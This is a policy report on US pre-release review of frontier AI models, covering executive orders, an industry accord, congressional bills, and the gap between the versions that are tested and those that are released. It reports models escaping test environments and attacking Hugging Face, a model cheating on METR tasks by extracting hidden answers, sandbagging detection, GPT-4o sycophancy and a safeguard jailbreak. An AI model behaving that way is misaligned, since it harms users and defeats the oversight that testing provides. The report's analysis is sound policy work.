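That reasoning does not apply to the rest of the framework. The government could publish the definition of a covered model, the steps of a review, the deadline for an answer and the way to contest one without revealing any test questions. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) notes that secrecy also leaves researchers, lawmakers and allied governments unsure how the policy will work. Conner worries that an administration could favour one company or political party over another without anyone finding out, because nobody outside can see who counts as a trusted partner.

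Another complaint concerns who makes the decisions. Under the June order, the NSA's director sets the threshold, and the order can also be read as letting the director decide on each model. The order gives CAISI, which had done more than 40 evaluations, no decision of its own and requires only consultation with its parent department, through NIST. The NSA has the expertise, but it also breaks into foreign networks and might value early access to a hacking tool for its own use. Spreading the reviews across several agencies, as the August framework reportedly does, reduces this problem but makes it harder to say who is responsible for a decision.

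CAISI has become less open. Days after the June order, officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its evaluations, according to *AISN #75*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an advocacy group. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. By then the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. If its findings go only to political officials, outsiders cannot tell whether a later decision was based on the tests.

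People on both sides of the argument appeal to competition with China. Trump postponed the first draft of the order because he feared that it would make the United States lose its lead, while Lutnick's letter relied on a rule meant to keep technology from Chinese and other foreign military intelligence. A delay of 13 or 19 days seems unlikely to make an American company lose its lead, but delays could matter more if reviews became routine and companies could not predict their length. Anthropic's finding that Kimi K2.7 could do what the Amazon researchers had made Fable do weakens the security argument, because the ban denied foreigners an ability that a Chinese model already offered.

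Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban also applied to security specialists working for America's international partners, who had been using the models for defence.

Critics who favour more regulation think the reviews are too weak. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit, told Roll Call (*Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*, 2026) that voluntary reviews could not deal with the problems that models like Mythos raise. Senator Josh Hawley said the same day that Congress should pass his bill to make reviews compulsory.

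### Testing at home before Britain

Britain's AI Security Institute has tested many leading models before release, also by agreement with their developers. In September the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the institute until the US government had tested them. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, a senior American official told Politico that the administration wanted to secure US systems before partners got the models, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

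Anthropic appears to have complied. It did not give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1, saying the model was available only to a set of American organisations. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged this to a parliamentary committee but wrote that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

It is reasonable for the United States to want to test a model first if the model can find flaws in American government systems. But a developer may then launch without a second opinion from one of the few other bodies able to give one. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the restriction and that American developers could again share unreleased models with the British institute, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

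### The accord and the deadline for auditors

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a short document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft, which had signed a CAISI testing agreement in May, was not among them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out the four layers of checks that each company promised to have:

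- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and after release, including whether it breaks into systems it should not touch
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes the problems

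The first of these is the only commitment in the 2026 US arrangements that expressly covers training. It followed incidents like the Hugging Face attack, in which models broke out of their test environments. The government's 30-day review would come too late to prevent such an incident, because it starts when a model is nearly finished and these models were still being tested.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it contains no penalties, names no agency to supervise it and sets no detailed technical standards for what an auditor must test. Two companies could therefore give their auditors very different instructions and both keep their promise. Like the audits in Illinois, the accord's audits need not involve testing the model.

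On 3 December, officials met the signatories and agreed on dates. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists them from a White House statement. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for monitoring whether its models enter systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for its controls, and will "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. The companies have four weeks to find auditors for work that Illinois will not require until January 2028.

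## Bills in Congress that would make pre-release review compulsory

A developer can still legally refuse a federal review of its model. Since September 2025, members of Congress from both parties have introduced bills to change that, most of them after the events of summer 2026. None had become law by early December. The bills differ most in what the government could examine and in whether a bad result could stop a release.

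### Code, data and weights on request

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the earliest of these bills on 29 September 2025. The U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would create a testing programme in the Energy Department, which runs some of the world's most powerful supercomputers. The programme would cover any system trained with more than 10^26 operations. The developer would have to take part and give the department, on request, the materials it needs for the tests. These may include:

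- the system's underlying code
- the data used to train it
- its weights
- the interface engine or other software that implements it
- detailed information about its training and architecture

The list is open-ended, so officials could also ask for an intermediate checkpoint or the optimiser values, provided that the developer still had them.

Officials could do far more with the weights than with an account on a hosted model. They could fine-tune their copy to remove its refusals and run tests that the company could not watch. A second copy would also increase the company's risk of theft. The bill has no rules on how the department must protect the material, who else in government may use it, or when officials must delete it.

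No one could deploy a covered system without meeting these duties. Deployment means giving anyone outside the company access, including by publishing the weights, so the ban would not cover internal use. The fine would be at least $1 million for each day of a violation, with no maximum, whereas California caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million.

The bill would require companies to take part in the programme before releasing a model, but it would not require the model to pass. A company could hand over everything, receive a report that its model would help terrorists build a weapon, and lawfully release it the next day. That makes the bill closer to a compulsory research programme than to a licensing system. Licensing might come later, since the department would have to recommend a permanent oversight system within 360 days, including certification and licensing requirements. The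 programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The bill's broad list of "adverse AI incidents" is also less of a burden because the bill sets no pass mark. The department would test for the likelihood of attacks on infrastructure, use by foreign adversaries, and a "significant erosion" of civil liberties, competition and labour markets. Loss of control includes any behaviour contrary to a system's instructions, which ordinary chatbots show every day. These definitions would need a lot of work before anyone could use them to refuse a release.

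The bill also defines "developer" broadly, covering anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered system for commercial use, without saying what counts as substantial. A start-up that fine-tuned a very large open-weight model could face the same duties and daily fine as the company that trained it.

Hawley argued that the risks of AI were growing "unchecked and underreported" and that testing would inform Congress and the public, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Blumenthal said that companies had rushed unsafe products to market. The bill has no system for reporting what goes wrong after release, and the article quotes Daniel Ho of Stanford University, who has warned that testing before release is not enough without such reports.

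*The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, published by MIRI, a research institute that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to everyone, calls the bill a great first step but criticises it for not requiring disclosure before training or internal use. The department could ask about a model in training, because the bill counts anyone who takes steps to start a training run as a developer, but officials would first have to know that the model existed.

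As of June 2026, Legisletter's *S. 2938* tracking page showed no action on the bill since its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced.

### Thirty days with the NSA

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. It would require a review similar to the voluntary one in Trump's June order. According to MeriTalk, the Commerce Department would write the regulations, and developers would have to give the NSA access to each covered model before its first release and before deploying a substantially modified version. They would also have to provide information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

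The review would last 30 days, and the government could extend it once by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model. This would let the government block a release, which the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would not. But if the government did not finish the review in time, the developer could release the model anyway.

Suppose the bill has become law, its regulations are in force, and the review period starts when the NSA gets access to a model. A company submits a model called Tern on 1 March 2028 and plans to launch it on 10 April. The first deadline is 31 March.

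- **The NSA finishes on time.** On 31 March it recommends that the company block requests for working attack code from customers it has not vetted. The company adds a filter within a week and launches on 10 April as planned.
- **The NSA extends the review.** The new deadline is 30 April. On 28 April the agency recommends further fine-tuning to weaken Tern's hacking ability. The company needs three weeks for this and launches on 19 May, 39 days late.
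- **The NSA misses the extended deadline.** The company launches on 1 May, three weeks late, without a completed review.

If the company then made a substantial modification and submitted the new version on 1 September, the review could last until 31 October. A company that made four such modifications could have a model under review for up to 240 days a year. It could work on the next version during a review, but the rule would still give companies a reason to combine changes into fewer, larger releases. The rule's effect would therefore depend heavily on how the regulations defined "substantial".

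Gottheimer's main argument for using a government agency is that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances. When he announced the bill in September, he said it was not about stopping AI but about making sure that "we can safely deploy AI", according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. The station reported that the NSA would have "full access", but did not say whether that included a copy of the weights or only the ability to query the model. The difference would greatly affect both the tests and the security risk.

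### When the tester runs out of time

The rule about missed deadlines resembles one that OpenAI proposed in early June 2026, in a blueprint for a federal law on frontier AI. OpenAI suggested that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before public release, by a deadline set in law. If CAISI missed the deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could deploy the model without penalty. Khan (2026) reviewed each provision of the blueprint in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, and concluded that such a rule binds developers least when the evaluator has the least capacity.

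If the NSA has two teams and each needs 20 days to review a model, they can finish six reviews within the 60-day maximum. If eight models arrive on the same day, two will reach the deadline unexamined, and their developers may release them. Those two could be the most dangerous of the eight. The agency could reduce this problem by quickly sorting the models and reviewing the most worrying ones first, but a company that expected a bad result would still gain by submitting its model at a busy time. Developers as a group would also have less reason to support a bigger budget for the agency.

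But if no model could be released until its review was complete, a staff shortage would block releases for an unknown length of time, and officials could block a company they disliked by never reviewing its models. Khan accepts that avoiding a single government gatekeeper is a legitimate aim. She proposes either funding the evaluator in proportion to the number of models or replacing automatic permission with a limited extension. Gottheimer's bill includes one extension, after which the developer may release the model.

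Automatic permission is easier to defend for a hosted model than for an open-weight release, because a late finding is of little use once the weights are public. Giving the reviewer more time for open-weight releases would make sense, but press accounts of Gottheimer's bill describe a single timetable.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill sets no deadline. It requires only that developers take part, so a company that had supplied everything could probably release its model while the department was still testing it. Officials might argue that taking part includes waiting for the result, and the bill does not settle the matter.

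Money alone might not prevent delays. A draft House bill from June 2026 would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. At that level of funding, Khan expects the main constraints to be shortages of experts, whom AI companies can pay far more, and of computers cleared for classified work. Running the tests needs much less computation than training a model.

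OpenAI also wanted CAISI to recommend changes without being able to approve or block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response, and would stay liable for severe harms. OpenAI argued that good evaluation needs several sources of expertise rather than one gatekeeper, and that reviews should not discourage gradual release. The company would itself be reviewed, so it has an interest in an evaluator that cannot block its releases. Khan thinks the arrangement could work for most risks but is weakest for catastrophic ones, because neither publicity nor a lawsuit can undo a catastrophe. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a system in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of models that failed its tests.

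### Private verifiers and emergency orders

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the 269-page June draft, called the Great American AI Act. In July they introduced its rules on frontier developers as a separate bill, with several changes. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) relies on outside assessors and gives the government an emergency power to stop a model, but it does not require a review before each release.

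The bill's duties build up in three tiers. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, must publish a report on the model by the time it is released and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework, hire an annual auditor and register with the Commerce Department. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending must retain an independent verification organisation, a private assessor that the department licenses.

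The auditor checks whether a company has followed its own framework, as in Illinois, while the verification organisation judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The organisation can see unredacted materials, records and systems, and must assess internal use as well as public release. It reports at least every six months, and the company has 14 days to describe how it will respond to any recommendations. Releases don't have to wait for a report, so a company could launch a new model between reports. The organisation would then have seven days to file an extra report if it found that the model had invalidated its earlier conclusions.

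Under the bill, a model's safety is "acceptable" if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A successful general-purpose model could meet this standard easily. If a model is expected to bring $100 billion in benefits and has a 10% chance of causing a disaster that costs $1 billion, the expected loss is $100 million, a thousandth of the benefit. Deaths would weigh more heavily, but the bill does not explain how to count them. The department could make the standard stricter through its licensing rules.

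Under the bill, the department would have to revoke an organisation's licence if models the organisation had verified turned out not to meet the standard, unless it had identified the problem and the developer failed to act. In return, people harmed in a catastrophe could sue an organisation only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

Supporters and critics disagree about whether private assessors should do this work. Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in favour of the June draft, argues that good tests do not exist yet and that someone has to develop the science quickly. Khan notes that there are only about five frontier developers, so a government team could examine all of them, and might be quicker to set up and more independent than a new industry that those developers pay. Her argument seems stronger for weapons tests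 that depend on classified knowledge than for judging a company's internal controls.

The Secretary of Commerce would have emergency power to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A verification organisation that finds such a risk to be imminent would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order would last 90 days, renewable on a fresh finding. Violators would face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

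These rules would have given Anthropic more protection than it had in June, when Lutnick's letter did not describe the security problem. An order would have to describe the danger, the conditions for lifting the order and any corrective action. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, and could then ask for a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. However, the Secretary could skip the notice in an emergency, and courts could review a provisional order before it became final only on constitutional grounds. A provisional order lasting 19 days, as long as Fable 5 was off the market, would have ended without a judge considering whether the danger was real.

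The bill would make this procedure the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It might not have prevented the June ban, because Lutnick's letter relied on a rule about foreign military intelligence. An administration that gave a similar reason again could argue that the bill's limit did not apply.

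An emergency order would also cover fine-tuned, compressed or merged versions of the model, and later models trained largely on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted together with them, not unrelated people who had already downloaded the weights. The bill treats publishing the weights of a hosted model as a substantial modification that requires a new report, but the developer could publish the report and the weights at the same time.

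### Overriding state laws

The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, from Rep. Trahan's office, names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of laws the bill is aimed at. States could argue from the word "new" that laws already in force would survive, though the summary shows that the sponsors did not intend this.

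States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and enforce laws that apply to everyone. The override expressly covers any state rule requiring developers to give an auditor access to weights, training data or source code. A state law that only required developers to keep their checkpoints might survive, since storing a file is not disclosure, an audit or an incident report. A court might disagree if developers had to keep the files in order to show them to an auditor.

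Supporters of an override argue that companies should not have to follow 50 different laws. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the bill, argued in June that a patchwork of state laws would make it harder for American companies to compete while doing little for consumers. State laws on frontier safety are so far mostly similar, however, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the June draft's main duties largely mirrored them.

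A bigger problem is that the FRONTIER Act's override of state laws would take effect immediately, while its main federal duties would start later. Khan, writing about OpenAI's blueprint, warned that if Congress overrode state laws before the federal replacement worked, there would be a period with neither. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, California could no longer enforce its rules on safety frameworks from that day. The department would have until 28 August 2027 to set up a way to report incidents, and the federal framework would not be due until 1 March 2028. Adding one sentence to delay the override until the federal rules were in force would solve this.

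The June draft would have overridden state rules on AI development for three years. Civil society groups, AI safety advocates and labour groups criticised this (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours of its release (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

Trahan has since moved closer to the critics' position. On 19 November she published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would keep state laws more protective than the federal one and override weaker ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported a week later that no revised bill text had followed, and asked whether Obernolte would still support such a version.

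### Shutdown powers and the newest proposals

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. It deals with models already in use. The Homeland Security Department would require companies to keep the ability to stop or shut down their systems, much as SB 1047 would have done in California. Companies would have to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the department could then order a slowdown or shutdown. According to Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026), Lieu pointed to the June restrictions on Anthropic, for which the Commerce Department had "awkwardly" resorted to an export law.

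The bill would do little before release. It covers a system only if the computing used to train it cost over $100 million and its operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A new model has earned nothing, so the bill would not cover it at launch unless regulators treated it as part of an existing product. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast therefore asks whether it would cover the attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test. OpenAI disclosed that attack two days before the sponsors introduced the bill.

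On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act. The outline includes safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties, outside checks and emergency authority to stop dangerous models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). States could adopt stricter rules. Maloy, a Utah Republican, said companies should be able to "show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. The sponsors are still asking for comments on the text.

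Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December as part of a package on frontier AI. The announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, describes the act as a way to oversee the most advanced and dangerous AI development. In September, Schiff (2026) called for legislation requiring independent monitors inside every AI company to evaluate and report risks, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. In October he argued that voluntary safeguards would not last because profit and global competition put careful companies at a disadvantage, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. Such monitors could follow a model through training, whereas under Gottheimer's bill the NSA would first see it shortly before release.

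Republican leaders in the Senate have been negotiating a bill of their own with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the bill would require developers to design models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, the developer could challenge the decision in federal court, and federal law would override state AI laws. The negotiators had not agreed on who would test the models or published a text.

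### How the bills compare

| | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | American AI Security Act | FRONTIER Act as introduced | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of systems above 10^26 operations | Developers of "covered" foundation models | Developers above 10^26 operations, with more duties for larger companies | Operators of systems with over $100 million in training compute and $500 million in yearly revenue |
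| What officials or assessors can reach | Code, training data and weights, on request | The model and information about training, tests and deployment plans | Materials, records and systems that the assessor reasonably needs | Incident reports |
| Who tests | Energy Department | NSA | Licensed private assessors, for the largest developers | No testing reported |
| Who can block | Nobody, if the developer takes part | NSA, through its recommendations | Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | Homeland Security Department, after an incident |
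| Time limit | None | 30 days, plus 30 | No wait before release; orders last 45 days, then 90 | No review before release |
| Penalty | At least $1 million a day | None reported | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million for breaking an order | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an order |
| State laws | No provision | None reported | Overrides three kinds of rule | None reported |
| Duty to keep weights or checkpoints | None | None reported | None | None reported |

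The texts of the Hawley-Blumenthal bill and the FRONTIER Act do not require developers to keep weights or checkpoints, and press accounts of the other two bills mention no such requirement. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Energy Department could build up an archive of the weights it requested, but a developer could delete any checkpoint before officials asked for it.

The FRONTIER Act requires the largest developers and their assessors to keep each assessment report and the "materials supporting the report" for at least five years. A regulator might argue that these materials include the weights of the tested model, but the bill does not define the phrase. The bill also lets the department order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, but, as under SB 1047, that would be impossible if the developer had deleted the tested version. A requirement to keep each assessed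 version for the same five years would fit easily into the existing clause.

### Objections and prospects

The summer's incidents helped the sponsors make their case. Houchin cited the attack on Hugging Face as the kind of event that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office. Jacobs pointed out that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other firms. These incidents are good evidence for compulsory reporting and oversight of testing, but weaker evidence for a review just before release, which, like the voluntary reviews, would come too late to prevent them.

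Industry has objected more to the details than to the idea of a federal law. The June draft drew complaints about its "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing requirements, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. OpenAI supports compulsory evaluation by an adviser that cannot block a release, and a federal override of state laws on the same risks. Companies could also raise trade secret and free speech objections in court. The data-sharing complaint would apply more strongly to the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which would let the government take the weights away, than to the FRONTIER Act, which lets developers set reasonable security rules for their assessors.

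The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any of these bills that has not passed by then must be reintroduced. Lieu said in November that his bill could still pass by then, but it was in the Homeland Security Committee. Gottheimer's bill is less than a month old and was with two House committees. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, cancelled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess.

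Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and a 56-44 Senate majority (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Lieu, who will be the fourth-ranking House Democrat, is drafting a bill on testing, audits and disclosure, and has said he would reject any law that stops states from going further. That makes the FRONTIER Act's original override of state laws less likely to pass. Trump has repeatedly rejected calls for more regulation and could veto any bill Congress passes. Democrats would need Republican votes to override a veto, so bills with sponsors from both parties may have the best chance.

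## Testing one version of a model and releasing another

A review before release is useful only if the model reviewers examined behaves like the one people use. Developers keep changing a model up to its launch and afterwards, so a test result applies only to one checkpoint with one set of safeguards and may not hold for the next version.

Safeguards alone can greatly change a model's test results. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside assessment of the model whose launch OpenAI limited in June. The launch candidate refused a task to design genetic sequences that would get past the screening systems of companies that make DNA to order. A version of the same checkpoint without trained refusals set a new high score on the task, using a known method that would be inconvenient for a criminal in practice. OpenAI switched off its content filters for the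 tests, so neither result shows how the model behaves with them on.

### How the released model comes to differ

Developers usually release a different version from the one they tested because they have trained the model further. OpenAI's *Scope of testing*, part of the 2024 system card for its o1 model, names two versions, a near-final checkpoint and the 5 December release. Between the two, OpenAI did more post-training to improve how the model followed instructions and formats. The company judged that its earlier tests for the most serious risks still applied, because these improvements were incremental and the base model had not changed. That is reasonable, but a model that follows instructions better may also complete a dangerous task that it previously failed. Repeating a few of the tests on the released version would be better evidence.

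Filters can change even faster than weights. The Decoder reports that Britain's AI Security Institute took six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request it tried. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify the final setup because of a configuration problem in the deployed version. Its published result therefore describes safeguards that OpenAI has since replaced. In June 2026, Anthropic corrected its system card for Fable 5 two days after launch, partly because the first edition described only the initial version of one group of safeguards.

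Compression is a less visible change. To make a large model cheaper to run, a developer may store each weight with less precision. Going from 16 bits per weight to 8 halves the file size and changes most of the stored values. The effect on behaviour is usually small, but testing the original model cannot confirm that for the compressed version.

A developer can replace the weights of a hosted model without users knowing, because the name on the website stays the same.

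### Three cases from April 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, with six months for GPT-4 but only days for o3. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, OpenAI ran some tests on checkpoints that it then developed further, which a former technical employee called bad practice. OpenAI replied that these checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

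The reply may well be true, but outsiders could not check it without both versions. Models with "nearly identical" weights can also behave differently, since even a little fine-tuning can noticeably change a model. The report also described a larger mismatch. Testers can fine-tune a model on specialist data to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it, but OpenAI had reportedly done this only with older, less capable models. Its safety report for o3-mini gave such a result for GPT-4o but not for any newer model.

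In the second case, Meta announced its Llama 4 models on 5 April and advertised a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick, in a post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). The score came from LMArena, a public ranking site where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The Maverick weights that Meta published for download were a different version.

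LMArena responded by releasing more than 2,000 of the comparisons. According to The Decoder (2025), they showed that the experimental version wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. In a statement reproduced by Willison, the site said Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference". Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* (2025) reports that when LMArena ranked the published version, it placed below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been available for some time. One user found the published version in 32nd place.

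Meta said it experimented with all sorts of versions. Despite its title, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the benchmark site's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that the name Meta submitted included the word "Experimental". A rule against testing one version and releasing another therefore has to be explicit.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an audit of LMArena's data, found that Meta tested 27 private variants in March, just before the launch. Choosing the highest-scoring variant inflates the result even without any tuning. If 27 variants were equally good and each score had a standard error of ten points, the top score would on average be about 20 points too high. In safety testing, a developer might instead be tempted to try many variants and submit the one that happened to look least dangerous.

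In the third case, OpenAI did test the version it released, but the tests missed the problem. On 24 and 25 April it rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them, a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, probably weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

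The combined model did well in automated tests and a small user trial. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no launch test for flattery and released the model. It expected the change to be subtle, so it did not announce it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* notes that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it reduced the problem without changing the weights by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began returning all users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It could do this because it still had a usable copy of that version.

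Requiring developers to keep the previous version of a model would cost them little, but none of the American or European rules described so far does so. Developers would need to store only the weights and the software and instructions needed to run them, not the much bulkier training state. The requirement would help only with hosted models, and it could not undo harm done before the developer switched back. The older version may also have flaws that the update fixed, so the developer or regulator should decide whether to return to it, rather than the switch being automatic.

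### What system cards now disclose

Recent system cards are more precise about which versions were tested. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic generally tested several snapshots during training and based its final judgment on both the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. In its September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also says that outside evaluators test "different iterations of the model", some with harmlessness training and some without.

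Earlier checkpoints can also help reveal sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's method for detecting this in an earlier model. The company sampled 1,000 test transcripts from two partly trained snapshots, the final snapshot, and a helpful-only snapshot, and had another model look for signs of refusal or deliberate error. Staff also examined large drops in scores between earlier and later checkpoints. So testing an earlier checkpoint is good practice, provided the developer also tests the final one.

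OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that several of its safety tests ran without the filters and monitoring used with the released model, so the scores do not describe what customers get. The card's figures for older models may come from later versions of those models, so they can differ from the figures OpenAI published at launch. The change log also lists corrections, including health scores that OpenAI revised 19 days after publication because it had misconfigured the original tests.

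All this still depends on the developer's word. SecureBio had access to several checkpoints of GPT-5.6 Sol and reported on the one "stated to be" the representative launch candidate. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures how well models work on their own, received what OpenAI described as the final checkpoint. Both used the models through OpenAI's servers, so neither could inspect the weights.

### Fingerprints, re-testing and continuing access

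A fingerprint, or hash, would let others check the developer's statement. A standard program reads the whole weights file and produces a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single weight gives a different one. If a developer had to register the fingerprint of the version it tested, an official with access to its servers could later compute the fingerprint of the version in use and compare the two. For an open-weight model, anyone who downloaded it could make the same comparison.

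Comparing fingerprints would have exposed the Llama 4 mismatch immediately. But a fingerprint cannot measure how much two versions differ, so a harmless correction looks the same as a dangerous new ability. The comparison also misses new filters, system prompts and tools unless the developer registers those separately. If the developer has deleted the tested file, it cannot be recovered from the fingerprint.

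Weights change often, so a rule must also specify which changes require new tests. One trigger is added computation. The European rule on modified models sets the threshold at a third of the computation used in the original training. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that modest further development can substantially change what a capable model can do, which suggests a much lower threshold. They also want developers to count computation spent on discarded branches and repeated runs, because a narrow count makes it easier to understate the total. They would exempt work done only to reduce risks to society. That exemption makes sense for deciding which companies a law covers, but a re-testing rule should not include it, because safety training also changes the model and can go wrong.

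The other trigger is a rise in measured ability. It catches cheap but powerful modifications, but it works only as well as the measurements, and METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how unreliable these can be. METR estimates the length of software task, in hours of human work, that a model completes half the time. Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted these attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not regard any of these figures as robust. A rule that required new tests when this number rose by half would be unworkable for such a model.

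Suppose a regulator combined the two triggers in the following rule, which applies before any changed version reaches users:

1. If only the filters or instructions around the model change, the developer repeats its safeguard tests on the complete system.
2. If the weights change, the developer also runs a short set of automated tests on a reduced-safeguard version.
3. The developer repeats the full assessment, with outside testers, if training since the last one exceeds 1% of the original computation, or if any short test score has risen by more than five points since then.

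A company applies the rule to a model called Curlew, trained with 10^26 operations.

| Version | Change | Training added since 1.0 | Biology score | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | First release | None | 60% | Full assessment |
| 1.1 | Fine-tuning | 0.3% | 62% | Safeguard tests and short tests |
| 1.2 | Fine-tuning | 0.6% | 64% | Safeguard tests and short tests |
| 1.3 | New filter | 0.6% | Not measured | Safeguard tests |
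| 1.4 | Fine-tuning | 0.9% | 66% | Full assessment |

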